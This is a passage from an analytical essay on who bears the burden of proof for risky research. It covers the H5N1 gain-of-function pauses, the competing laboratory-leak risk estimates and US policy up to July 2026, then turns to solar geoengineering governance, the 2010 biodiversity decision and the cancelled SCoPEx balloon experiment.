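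In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause on research to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that they extended the pause by almost eight months and formally ended it after a year. They said that by then some countries had met the conditions for resuming the work and others were close. As with the Berg letter on recombinant DNA, scientists voluntarily changed the default in their own field. But the same scientists also decided when the pause had achieved its purpose.

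### The 2014 funding pause

In 2012 the US government introduced its first policy on "dual-use" research, meaning research that someone could also use to do harm, and in 2013 it introduced a policy on funding H5N1 experiments. In 2014 government laboratories had a series of accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1. That October the Obama administration paused new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent or more transmissible in mammals through the air. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) It also asked researchers who already had funding for such work to pause voluntarily. Lipsitch and Inglesby counted about 18 affected NIH projects, out of more than 250 on these viruses.

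Fineberg thought this shifted the burden to the people who wanted to proceed, more emphatically than the 2012 policy had. They now had to show that an experiment was safe and beneficial enough to be worth doing. The evidence had changed much less than the burden. The accidents showed that good laboratories make mistakes, but nobody had learned anything new about whether the ferret strains could spread among people.

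Some prominent scientists agreed that the government should assess the risks but opposed a pause in the meantime, because it would damage laboratories and careers. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that these scientists could still do every other kind of research on infectious disease. They did not want to permanently ban everything the pause covered, although they already thought the case against making bird flu more transmissible was clear. The two sides disagreed about whether the default during the assessment should be to pause or continue the research. This mattered because the pause lasted more than three years, compared with about seven months for the one on recombinant DNA research.

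### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, then at a health security centre in Baltimore, wanted the assessment to use numbers, and they offered a rough calculation for experiments on contagious, virulent flu:

expected deaths = chance of an infection × chance that it spreads worldwide × deaths in the pandemic

One estimate of the risk that a laboratory infection will cause a pandemic starts from American reports from 2004 to 2010 on the most tightly regulated pathogens. Workers caught four infections in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second strictest of four levels. The reports covered 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year), so the infection rate was 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. Published models put the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak at between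 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the infection rate by this chance gives a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population. At those rates, a new strain that killed between 1 and 60 per cent of the people it infected would kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people. The expected toll is between 2,000 and 1.6 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work. The range is wide mainly because the strain's fatality rate is unknown. These figures are corrected from the first published version, which put the smallest pandemic at 2 million deaths.

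Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative. They said it might be too high because many of these experiments take place in laboratories with extra safeguards, because staff may have vaccines and antiviral drugs, or because a strain that spreads among ferrets might not spread among people. They said it might also be too low because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, which dilutes the rate for level 3, and because some countries have weaker safety rules. Separate records from a US government institute gave a higher rate, about one infection per 100 years of full-time work.

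### How Fouchier reached 33 billion years

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, answered in January 2015 that these were averages for ordinary laboratories and that his was not ordinary. His staff handle viruses only inside airtight cabinets, through fitted gloves. They work in pairs with animals, have high levels of antibodies from vaccination and take an antiviral drug after any possible exposure. He began with the same American reports and reduced the infection rate in several steps:

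| Assumption | Reduces the rate by a factor of | Infections per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|
| Official data, all pathogens | – | 2 in 1,000 |
| None of the reported infections was viral, so count fewer than one instead of four | 4 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Ten people have access, compared with about 34 in an average laboratory in the data | 3.4 | 1.4 in 10,000 |
| Better equipment, training and working practices | 10 | 1.4 in 100,000 |
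| Vaccination prevents 65 per cent of infections | 3 | 5 in a million |
| Antiviral drugs prevent 80 per cent of the rest | 5 | 1 in a million |

He then reduced the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on. Vaccines and drugs would cut the amount of virus the worker gave off a hundredfold, and quarantine would cut the number of people exposed by the same factor. A virus adapted to ferrets would spread at most half as well among people. Together these reductions lower Lipsitch and Inglesby's 5 to 60 per cent to between 2.5 and 30 in a million. On these figures his laboratory would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years, which he called negligible because the planet is only about 5 billion years old.

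The two estimates of the chance of a pandemic differ by a factor of about 40 million. The reductions for infection contribute a factor of 2,000, and the reductions for onward spread contribute a further factor of 20,000.

### Who has to supply the missing numbers

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby examined each of these steps. Their clearest objection is statistical. Zero events in n trials rule out only rates above about 3/n, but Fouchier used 1/n. He also excluded bacterial infections but included the years laboratories spent working on bacteria, which makes virus laboratories look safer than can be concluded from the data. Even with all 2,044 laboratory-years included, 3/n is about 1.5 in 1,000, so the absence of viral infections hardly changes the original estimate of 2 in 1,000.

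Their other objections concern the safeguards:

- Fouchier had no data for the tenfold reduction he attributed to better equipment and training.
- The original infection rate already includes many workers who had vaccines and prompt treatment, so subtracting the benefit again counts it twice.
- For some strains no licensed vaccine exists, and until the experiment is over nobody can know whether a vaccine or drug works against the new virus.
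- If the drugs and vaccine do work, clinical studies suggest that they reduce infectiousness by a factor of five to eight, not 100.
- Quarantine helps only if someone notices the infection, and in many past cases nobody did.

In the three accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that had recently made the news, staff sent material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless. Even the best safety cabinets in that laboratory don't protect people in the one that receives the material. This undermines most of Fouchier's calculation, because his safeguards can all fail together.

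Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited Ord and colleagues' argument that a very low estimate of risk is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Suppose there is a 99.9 per cent chance that Fouchier's calculation is right and a 0.1 per cent chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's is right instead. The expected toll is then at least a thousandth of theirs, or between 2 and 1,600 deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier's calculation rests on a chain of eight assumptions, several of them guesses, which justifies far less than 99.9 per cent confidence.

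Fouchier was right that special equipment should count for something. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed, but wanted impartial assessors to decide how much. They disagreed with him about who had to produce the evidence. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought it reckless to assume a large safety factor without data when a mistake could kill millions, so an unproven safeguard should get little credit. Fouchier complained that another critic had offered no scientific justification for how the figures should change to reflect the safeguards in Rotterdam, as if the critic had to measure their effect. Lipsitch and Inglesby had the better case, since Fouchier ran the laboratory and outsiders could not get its accident reports.

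### Klotz's fourteen deaths

The other critic, Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*. If each laboratory has a one in a million chance of an infection per year, then 30 laboratories working for ten years have a combined chance of about 0.03 per cent. Klotz gave each infection a 10 per cent chance of causing a pandemic, and assumed that a pandemic would infect 20 per cent of seven billion people and kill 10 per cent of them, or 140 million. That makes 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. Klotz wrote that no ethics board would approve a study that it expected to kill 14 people a year. With the official infection rate of 2 in 1,000, the same calculation gives 28,000 expected deaths per laboratory per year.

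Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, objected to three of the inputs. He said that only a little over a handful of laboratories did this work, not 30, that all of them had strict safeguards, and that 140 million deaths was out of line with past pandemics. The number of laboratories doesn't affect the figure of 14 deaths, which is for one laboratory. As for past pandemics, the 1918 flu killed about 50 million people, by a common estimate, out of fewer than two billion, a larger share than Klotz's 2 per cent.

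Fouchier's objection to the 10 per cent chance of spread was more important. Klotz had used Fouchier's figure for infections but not his figure for the chance that an infection would spread, and had not explained why. With Fouchier's figure of less than one in 100,000, the expected toll falls from 14 deaths a year to about one every 700 years. The difference depends entirely on whether vaccines, drugs and quarantine would stop an infected worker from passing on the virus. Since those measures work only if someone notices the exposure, a figure near 10 per cent seems easier to defend than one in 100,000.

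Fouchier conceded three of Lipsitch and Inglesby's points. The tenfold reduction for better equipment was an assumption that needed more analysis. Vaccines were not readily available for some kinds of bird flu. And biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the laboratory, though he added that his facility had security measures he could not disclose.

A moderate estimate would accept the tenfold reduction and reject the rest. The chance of infection is then 2 in 10,000 per laboratory-year, which is also Klotz's guess for a laboratory with rigorous safety practices. Combined with Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figures for spread and deaths, this gives about 200 expected deaths a year. The true number could be much lower if the new strain turned out to be harmless to people, but it would be hard to reach a negligible number without relying on Fouchier's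 weaker assumptions.

### Ferrets, people and the value of the research

Fouchier's argument that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread poorly among people weakens the case for the experiments, which virologists had justified by saying that the results would help predict which bird flu viruses could cause a human pandemic. If ferrets are a poor guide to people, the virus is less dangerous, but the research is also less useful. *Reply to “Can limited scientific value of potential pandemic pathogen experiments justify the risks?”* (Casadevall, Howard and Imperiale, 2014) makes the same argument against Lipsitch, who had doubted that the ferret results revealed anything about people while warning that the virus might cause a pandemic.

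Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that uncertainty about whether ferret results apply to people does not reduce risk and benefit equally. Suppose that one in four strains that spread among ferrets would be highly dangerous to people. The expected death toll then falls to a quarter of the original estimate but remains enormous, while health officials who rely on the ferret results will prepare for the wrong strain three times out of four. Their reply to Fouchier concludes that this could cancel the benefit or even reverse it. That conclusion is too strong, because a warning that is right a quarter of the time can be very useful if far fewer than a quarter of natural strains are highly dangerous and false alarms do little harm.

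The record of warnings based on flu mutations has not been encouraging. CDC scientists used mutations from the ferret studies to decide which outbreaks to treat as urgent, but it is unclear whether this improved their decisions, because nobody has ever identified a pandemic flu strain before the pandemic began. The strain that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known warning signs.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also argued that the experiments should be compared with other uses of the same money, such as other flu research, better surveillance or new treatments, rather than with doing nothing. Other research could also have unforeseen benefits, which defenders often cite in favor of the experiments. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, base a similar requirement on the Nuremberg Code, a statement of research ethics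 written after the Second World War. They take it to permit an experiment that endangers lives only if the benefits are great enough and no safer method could achieve them. This adds to the proponent's burden, because showing that an experiment is useful is not enough.

Fouchier pointed out that nature produces a flu pandemic about every 30 years, far more often than he expected any laboratory to. This resembles the "asteroid test" for colliders, which Kent rejected because a large natural risk doesn't excuse an additional one. The argument is stronger for virology because flu research might prevent some of the natural deaths, whereas a collider does nothing about asteroids. If natural pandemics killed a million people every 30 years, or about 33,000 a year, a laboratory expected to cause 200 deaths a year would have to prevent 0.6 per cent of the natural deaths to offset them, and one expected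 to cause 2,000 would have to prevent 6 per cent. Preventing 0.6 per cent is conceivable for a very successful research programme, but the defenders never showed that ferret experiments achieved it.

### The 2016 assessment and two review frameworks

NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to do the assessment meant to settle these questions. Its 2016 report mostly compared modified viruses with natural ones, because data on human error in laboratories were too poor to estimate the absolute risk reliably. The assessment could help identify which experiments were more dangerous than ordinary virology, but it could not show whether Fouchier or his critics were closer to the truth, so officials still had to decide who would bear the burden of proof.

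In an ethical analysis written for the same process, Selgelid advised against drawing a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable experiments. He instead placed each study on a spectrum according to eight considerations, including the importance of the question, the availability of safer methods and whether other countries accepted the risk. This approach helps people think about an experiment, but it provides no default decision for experiments in the middle, Charo's grey zone.

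The advisory board recommended ending the pause once a system of review was in place. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended it in December 2017, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains. The new framework covered experiments that enhanced pathogens likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. Before the government would fund such an experiment, reviewers had to find that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would answer the question equally well.

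The framework put the burden on the proponent, but only for work that fell within its definition. A researcher whose pathogen could cause a pandemic, but was not likely to, could proceed under the ordinary rules. The framework also excluded natural pathogens, however dangerous. In practice, much depended on who decided whether a project qualified, and outsiders could see little of how they decided. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, asked the government to publish its reviews before the work began and to require approval from senior officials.

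In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a single policy to replace the 2017 framework and the separate rules on dual-use research. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it.

### COVID-19 and the executive order

Some people think that the virus that causes COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan that studied bat coronaviruses, and others think that it reached people from infected animals. Neither side has proved its case, and they also disagree about whether the research in Wuhan counted as gain-of-function.

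The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 remains unsettled, but it affected the burden of proof. In 2015 Fouchier could point out that more than a century of influenza research had produced no recorded release. (Some people blame a laboratory for a 1977 epidemic, but he regarded its cause as unknown.) After 2020, millions of people thought a laboratory might already have caused a pandemic, and not everyone still accepted "it has never happened" as a reply. An unproven leak can't show how often leaks occur, so it should change estimates of the risk only a little, but the suspicion of one put political pressure on researchers to reassure the public.

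The May 2025 order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It gave officials 120 days to produce a new policy, but they took more than 14 months. Meanwhile, the default was for researchers to wait, regardless of what they could have shown about a particular experiment.

### The policy of July 2026

The United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by two conditions. First, the work must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

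- making a biological agent more harmful (which includes creating mirror organisms);
- weakening immunity to the agent or the effect of vaccines against it;
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

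Second, the work must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or large losses in farming. The policy also has a category called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, for work that might produce one of these outcomes. The government can fund this work only after a review confirms that it does not belong in the banned category.

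Every researcher who applies for federal life sciences funding must state in writing whether the project falls into either category, and the researcher's institution must certify the application. If the project may qualify, the researcher and an institutional committee prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the funding agency is still interested, the researcher and committee write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it cannot become dangerous gain-of-function research. A single national review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, or within 30 in a public health emergency or for work critical to national security.

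Researchers must also keep checking their work after receiving funding. Anyone whose project unexpectedly enters the banned category must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If a researcher fails to recognise and report such a result, both the researcher and the institution can lose their funding and be barred from new federal money for up to five years. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work raises no concern.

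The new policy places a stricter burden on proponents than the 2017 framework did. Under the 2017 framework, a proponent could win approval for a very dangerous experiment by showing that it was valuable enough. Now the proponent mainly has to show that the experiment is not very dangerous, and a project that fails this test is supposed to get no funding.

The policy doesn't ban privately funded work. The government says a ban would require new legislation, and has asked a working group to look at the options. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must report any privately funded work of this kind once a year, but a company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks. NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines had the same gap in 1976. The gap is harder to defend here, because a virus that escapes from a private laboratory is just as contagious as one that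 escapes from a federally funded laboratory.

### Supporters and critics of the policy

NIH justifies the policy on the grounds that in some clear cases the potential benefits of the research do not outweigh the potential risks, so nobody should do it anywhere. In remarks quoted by Salgado (2026) in *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit federal ban on research that can "significantly endanger American lives" and praised its enforcement and transparency. His praise has some merit. The earlier dispute showed how hard it is for outsiders to estimate the risk of a laboratory they can't inspect, and a written statement backed by penalties gives researchers a reason to look for dangers in their own work.

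The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the policy's categories are so broad that they will make it harder to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of "taking the risk of prohibiting research" (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). His point is that a ban is also risky, because the lost research might have stopped a natural pandemic. This is true in principle, but it is a weak reply to the estimates of Lipsitch, Inglesby and Klotz without examples of banned experiments that would save many lives and have no safer substitute.

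The complaint about wording is more persuasive. Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the vague language will cause more confusion about what the government will fund, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The banned category requires a "substantial risk" of one of the outcomes, while the reviewable one covers work that "could potentially" lead to it. Under the policy, a project has such potential if experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". None of these phrases has a number attached. A footnote directs officials to weigh a project's contribution to new medicines against its possible harm, which leaves it unclear whether a large enough benefit can take a project out of the banned category.

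Some of the seven outcomes also describe routine work. Researchers often adapt a human virus to mice to test drugs against it, which changes the species the virus can infect. At the 2014 symposium, Christophe Fraser, who was worried about a small number of very dangerous flu experiments, still warned against rules that would hinder developing animal models for SARS and MERS. Under the 2026 policy, such a project needs a review if it "could" have serious consequences for society, and a cautious official can say that of almost any work on a human pathogen.

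The penalties worsen the effect of vague wording. A researcher who fails to flag a dangerous project may lose five years of funding, while one who flags a harmless project loses some months, and one who avoids the subject loses nothing. The National Academies recorded Charo's 2014 warning that ambiguous rules could drive young scientists away from a field. The government presumably wants to discourage the most dangerous experiments to some degree, but the policy will also discourage researchers whose work is safe but hard to prove safe.

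The United States Government set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for the national review body and 17 November for guidance from the funding agencies, although another passage gives the agencies until January. Research institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees and train their staff. The suspension of May 2025 remains in force for all potentially dangerous work until both the guidance and the review body are in place. If the agencies fall behind, researchers with a good case for their work have to wait because nobody can review it.

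## Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting slightly more sunlight back into space. The warming it would offset is already happening, whereas the pandemic that gain-of-function research might help prevent may never come. Objectors fear that using the technology could cause a catastrophe, while many proponents fear a catastrophe without it. This makes it much harder to say which default is cautious.

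### A large eruption every year

The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release tiny particles, or a gas that forms them, into the stratosphere, the layer of stable air above the weather. The usual candidate is sulphur dioxide, which turns into droplets of sulphuric acid that scatter sunlight. Rain removes these droplets from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere they can last for a year or more.

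Volcanoes naturally produce the kind of cooling that solar geoengineering aims for. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the Earth's average surface temperature fell by about half a degree Celsius over the next year or so. The cooling faded as the resulting droplets settled. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Solar Radiation Modification*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, estimates that matching a large eruption every year could cool the planet by up to 1°C. It gives a cost as low as $20 billion, which is an annual figure in the study it cites.

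The natural-analogue argument from Pinatubo is weaker than the physicists' argument from white dwarfs. The eruption is good evidence that injection would cool the planet, but it was a single burst. Nobody has observed decades of continuous injection, or what happens when it stops. The eruption also thinned the ozone layer, and less rain fell on land the following year, so objectors can cite it too.

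Some of the feared harms are regional. Cooling would be uneven and would also change rainfall. Lazard (2026), in the collection *Planetary Power*, reports that cooling could begin within months, but that in some regions climate models differ on whether rainfall would rise or fall. A country that suffered a drought after the injections began might blame them, and the claim would be hard to prove or disprove. Sulphur particles could also cause acid rain. Because the method leaves carbon dioxide in the air, the oceans would continue to acidify.

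The most catastrophic feared outcome is termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if the injections suddenly stopped. If the particles had been offsetting 1°C of warming and most of it returned within ten years, the planet would warm about four times as fast as its recent rate of roughly a quarter of a degree per decade, even without counting new emissions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that thousands of species could disappear abruptly and that many people could die. A short interruption would do much less harm, because flights could restart before most of the particles had settled. The dangerous case is a war or an economic collapse that stops the flights and prevents anyone from resuming them.

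### Catastrophe on both sides

In November 2026 an alliance of campaign groups called using geoengineering to manage excess warming "a death sentence for the Global Majority world", meaning most people outside the rich countries. Their statement, which appears in Global Justice Ecology Project's *COP31 Slammed for Putting Risky and Dangerous Technologies Over Real Climate Action* (2026), also attacks carbon removal. By contrast, Sikina Jinnah, a political scientist who has helped to oversee geoengineering research, told UC Santa Cruz that there is a moral responsibility to consider the technology because those who did least to cause climate change will suffer most from it.

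Proponents argue that cutting emissions is no longer enough. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that the United Nations now accepts that limiting warming to 1.5°C is out of reach. It describes a summit in Reykjavik in October 2026, where more than 250 researchers, advocates and funders discussed deliberately intervening in the climate. Joshua Elliott, who directs the programme that organised the summit, said that anyone paying attention could see that "we are screwed".

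The expected-cost rule can handle this in principle. Suppose the chance of a climate catastrophe is 10 per cent, geoengineering would halve it, and geoengineering has a 3 per cent chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe. Using it would lower the total chance of catastrophe from 10 to about 8 per cent. If its own risk were 6 per cent, the total would rise to about 11 per cent. Nobody can currently estimate either risk well enough to tell these two cases apart, so the decision again depends on a presumption.

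The precautionary principle doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof, because both sides can use it. Under the Rio version, an objector can treat geoengineering as the threat and a ban as the cost-effective measure against it, while a proponent can treat climate change as the threat and aerosols as the measure, since $20 billion a year is cheap by the standards of climate policy. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports researchers' conclusion that international law points away from solar geoengineering. The Wingspread version, which puts the burden on the proponent, would support that conclusion, but the Rio wording alone doesn't settle the question.

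The burden of proof is easier to assign if using the technology and studying it are considered separately. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects large-scale use to be technically feasible in under ten years, but nobody could responsibly start tomorrow, so placing the burden on proponents of deployment does little harm for now. Delaying research could do more harm, because if a climate emergency arrives in twenty years, governments may have to choose between a poorly understood intervention and none.

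### The biodiversity decision of 2010

The nearest thing to a worldwide default is a decision on geoengineering that members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted in October 2010. Nearly every country except the United States has joined the treaty. The Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* gives the text. Without effective global regulation, governments should ensure that nobody carries out geoengineering that could affect biodiversity until an "adequate scientific basis" justifies it and someone has properly considered the environmental, social, economic and cultural risks.

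The decision exempts "small scale scientific research studies" that meet four conditions. A study must take place "in a controlled setting", follow the convention's rule against damaging the environment of other countries, and be needed to gather specific scientific data. Researchers must also thoroughly assess its possible environmental impacts beforehand.

This rule requires proponents to prove safety but exempts some research. The members did not define the standard of proof, "adequate", or appoint anyone to decide when a proponent had met it. In 2012 they noted that no geoengineering method yet met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability, and that countries had no common view of where regulation should be based.

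The decision only "invites" governments to consider the text as guidance. Campaigners usually call it a moratorium, which overstates its force. When the convention's secretariat asked members in 2013 and 2015 what they had done to follow the decision, five countries replied.

At the 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, members went a little further and urged each other to implement the earlier decisions. Third World Network, which follows such talks on behalf of developing countries, reports that Pacific island states had pushed for this. According to ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024), those states also wanted a paragraph warning of "serious and irreversible impacts" and of uncontrolled field experiments, but Saudi Arabia had it removed. ETC Group campaigns against geoengineering and gives a hostile account of Saudi Arabia's motive, but the final text does lack the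 warning.

Campaigners tried again at preparatory talks in Panama in October 2025, but Fernández Pradel (2025), in *CBD*, found that governments only recalled the old decisions in the preamble. The Convention on Biological Diversity's draft for the October 2026 conference in Yerevan, Armenia, likewise reaffirmed the 2010 and 2024 texts in its opening lines. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 31 October with agreement on all the major texts. If the final decision kept the draft's wording, countries did not tighten the 2010 rule or define an adequate scientific basis.

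### Evidence that only deployment could supply

Critics of the 2010 rule say it is circular, because proponents must have an adequate scientific basis before they go ahead but may have to go ahead to get one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this a "chicken/egg challenge", because understanding the risks may require some form of outdoor testing, and large outdoor tests could cause some of the harms in question.

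The problem is more serious for some research questions than for others. Computer models and laboratory work can answer some of them, and the 2010 exception clearly covers those methods. ETC Group (2010) read it as permitting much of the research then under way, including computer modelling. Releasing a few kilograms of particles from a balloon could help to show how they clump together, react with ozone and spread out behind an aircraft. It is unclear whether the exception covers such a release, because the decision doesn't specify whether the open air can be a "controlled setting". The researchers could also argue that the rule doesn't apply because a release this small won't affect biodiversity.

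No small experiment can show what years of aerosol injection would do to the monsoon. A test a hundredth the size of the Pinatubo eruption would cool the planet by perhaps 0.005°C, while average temperature commonly varies naturally by a tenth of a degree or more from one year to the next. Local rainfall varies far more. Researchers would need a test so large and long to see the effect clearly that it would amount to deployment.

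The objection fails for small studies, because the rule leaves some room for them, but it holds against anyone who demands direct proof that full deployment is safe. The German complainant who wanted the LHC tested for safety without being run made the same kind of demand. A workable standard would have to allow indirect evidence, such as models that correctly predicted the effects of the next big eruption, and then require that injections increase slowly enough to be stopped if something looked wrong. Even a slow increase would not rule out damage that takes decades to appear.

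### SCoPEx and a kilogram of chalk

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) revealed more about the rules for solar geoengineering research than about the stratosphere. Harvard professors David Keith and Frank Keutsch wanted to send a balloon with propellers to a height of about 20 kilometres, where it would release around a kilogram of material, probably calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk. The balloon would then fly back through the resulting plume, about a kilometre long, and measure how the particles behaved.

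Hardly anyone argued that the release itself was dangerous. A kilogram is about one 15-billionth of what Pinatubo emitted, and calcium carbonate is not toxic. The researchers could have met almost any standard of proof if they had only needed to show that the experiment would not hurt anyone.

In 2019 Harvard set up an external committee to advise on whether and how the experiment should proceed. The first flight, planned for June 2021 near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would only have tested the balloon and its equipment, without releasing any particles. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people of northern Europe, and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the committee to demand that it stop the project. They complained that nobody had consulted them. They also argued that stratospheric injection carried a risk of catastrophe, including from sudden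 termination, and that the prospect of it could weaken efforts to cut emissions. On those grounds they opposed SCoPEx anywhere, not just in Sweden.

The committee recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had engaged with people in Sweden, and it never took place. *An Update on SCoPEx*, by the Harvard vice provosts Shaw and Stock, reports that the team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work. Keutsch abandoned the experiment in March 2024, but the update doesn't give a reason. The UN Scientific Advisory Board attributes the cancellation to strong public pressure, while UC Santa Cruz, where Jinnah teaches, mentions "a variety of reasons". Public pressure clearly stopped the Swedish flight, but it may not fully explain why the experiment was abandoned three years later.

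### What a small experiment might lead to

The Saami Council's case concerned everything that might follow from SCoPEx. An experimenter can show that a kilogram of chalk is harmless, but can't prove what governments will do with the results decades later. No researcher could meet a burden of proof on that question, however small the experiment.

The worry that research will lead to deployment is still reasonable. A first experiment can make a second look normal, and a funded programme creates careers and companies that depend on its continuing. People may also put less effort into cutting emissions if they expect a cheap substitute, a problem known as moral hazard. ETC Group thinks big polluters like geoengineering for that reason. The evidence on moral hazard is mixed, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board takes the concern seriously but also cites research that casts doubt on it. Scientists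 have modelled solar geoengineering for more than 50 years without anyone deploying it at scale. Modelling is a much smaller step than building aircraft, but this record counts against the idea that research leads to deployment by its own momentum.

Defenders of research reply that ignorance might not prevent deployment either. A frightened government could go ahead anyway and do it badly. Suppose that without further research there is a 20 per cent chance that someone eventually deploys the technology, and a 50 per cent chance that deployment then goes disastrously wrong. The overall chance of disaster is 10 per cent. If research raises the chance of deployment to 30 per cent but lowers the chance of failure to 30 per cent, the overall chance falls to 9 per cent. If it lowers the chance of failure only to 40 per cent, the overall chance rises to 12. (This leaves out the benefits of a successful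 deployment, which favour research, and any neglect of emissions cuts, which counts against it.)

The two sides therefore disagree about how much research would increase the chance of deployment, how many mistakes it would prevent, and whether anyone would deploy without it. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the climate. If that's right, it weakens the argument that research must prepare the world for a reckless billionaire or a small state. Large governments would remain a concern, since they could afford a geoengineering programme and might be more willing to start one if scientists had made it look respectable.

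All these effects were probably tiny for one balloon. SCoPEx would have improved a few numbers in the models, but it would not have shown whether the monsoon would fail. It mattered mainly as a precedent, so people reasonably argued about that. But they should have argued about a research programme, with a government or international body deciding how far it could go. Asking two professors to answer for the future of the whole technology before they could test a balloon put the burden of proof on people who had no power to meet it.

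### The committee's lessons and its critics

Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for part of its existence, writes in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that the members built their review from scratch. Its four parts covered the project's finances, scientific merit, legality and engagement with society. Bedsworth thinks the biggest problem was that Harvard created the committee when the project was already several years old, so members could not influence the early choices and outsiders saw them as an afterthought. Some accused Harvard of setting up the committee just to justify the experiment.

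Jinnah, who co-chaired the committee for nearly two years, says the researchers had proposed their experiment in a "governance desert". The committee's final report recommends that scientists start talking to the public as early as possible and include social scientists in the team that designs the research. It also recommends that they not assume they know what will worry a community, and that they be ready to change their plans in response to what people tell them. Jinnah and some other members would have wanted more of this engagement before recommending that SCoPEx proceed.

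This is sensible advice about procedure, but it leaves the standard of proof open. A research team could follow all of it and still face opposition from a group like the Saami Council, which wanted no such experiment anywhere. The committee could treat that opposition as a concern to weigh or as a veto. If local consent is necessary, it is unclear why people near the launch site should have more say than farmers in India, who have nothing at stake in the balloon flight but far more at stake in eventual deployment.

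One of the lead investigators said of the Swedish cancellation that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". Bedsworth finds this alarming and sees it as a reason to set up predictable rules quickly. She expects researchers to react the same way to the 2024 decision by city officials in Alameda, California, to halt a test that sprayed sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier to study how to brighten clouds. She respects that decision and attributes it partly to a lack of open engagement, but considers both experiments responsible and well designed.

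The incentive she describes is real. In 2022, while SCoPEx was still waiting for approval, someone in Britain tested a balloon designed to carry sulphur to high altitude, despite scientists' serious concerns. The Harvard process most burdened the team that had volunteered for scrutiny and did not constrain people who never asked permission.

### Non-use, state bans and private companies

Some scholars want to rule solar geoengineering out rather than keep looking for the right conditions for it. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a 2022 proposal signed by hundreds of researchers, would commit governments to no public funding for developing the technology, no outdoor experiments on their territory, no patents, no deployment even if someone else develops it, and no endorsement by international bodies. Ordinary climate research could continue.

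The non-use proposal's main argument is political. Its supporters believe that no worldwide system could govern solar geoengineering fairly, so better data about particles would not change their minds. Under the 2010 decision, a proponent could in theory produce enough evidence to go ahead, whereas non-use rules the technology out, so there is no burden of proof to meet. This position is coherent, and perhaps correct about deployment. It is harder to defend for research, because the claim that nobody could govern the technology is a prediction, and experience with small, closely supervised experiments is one of the few ways to test it.

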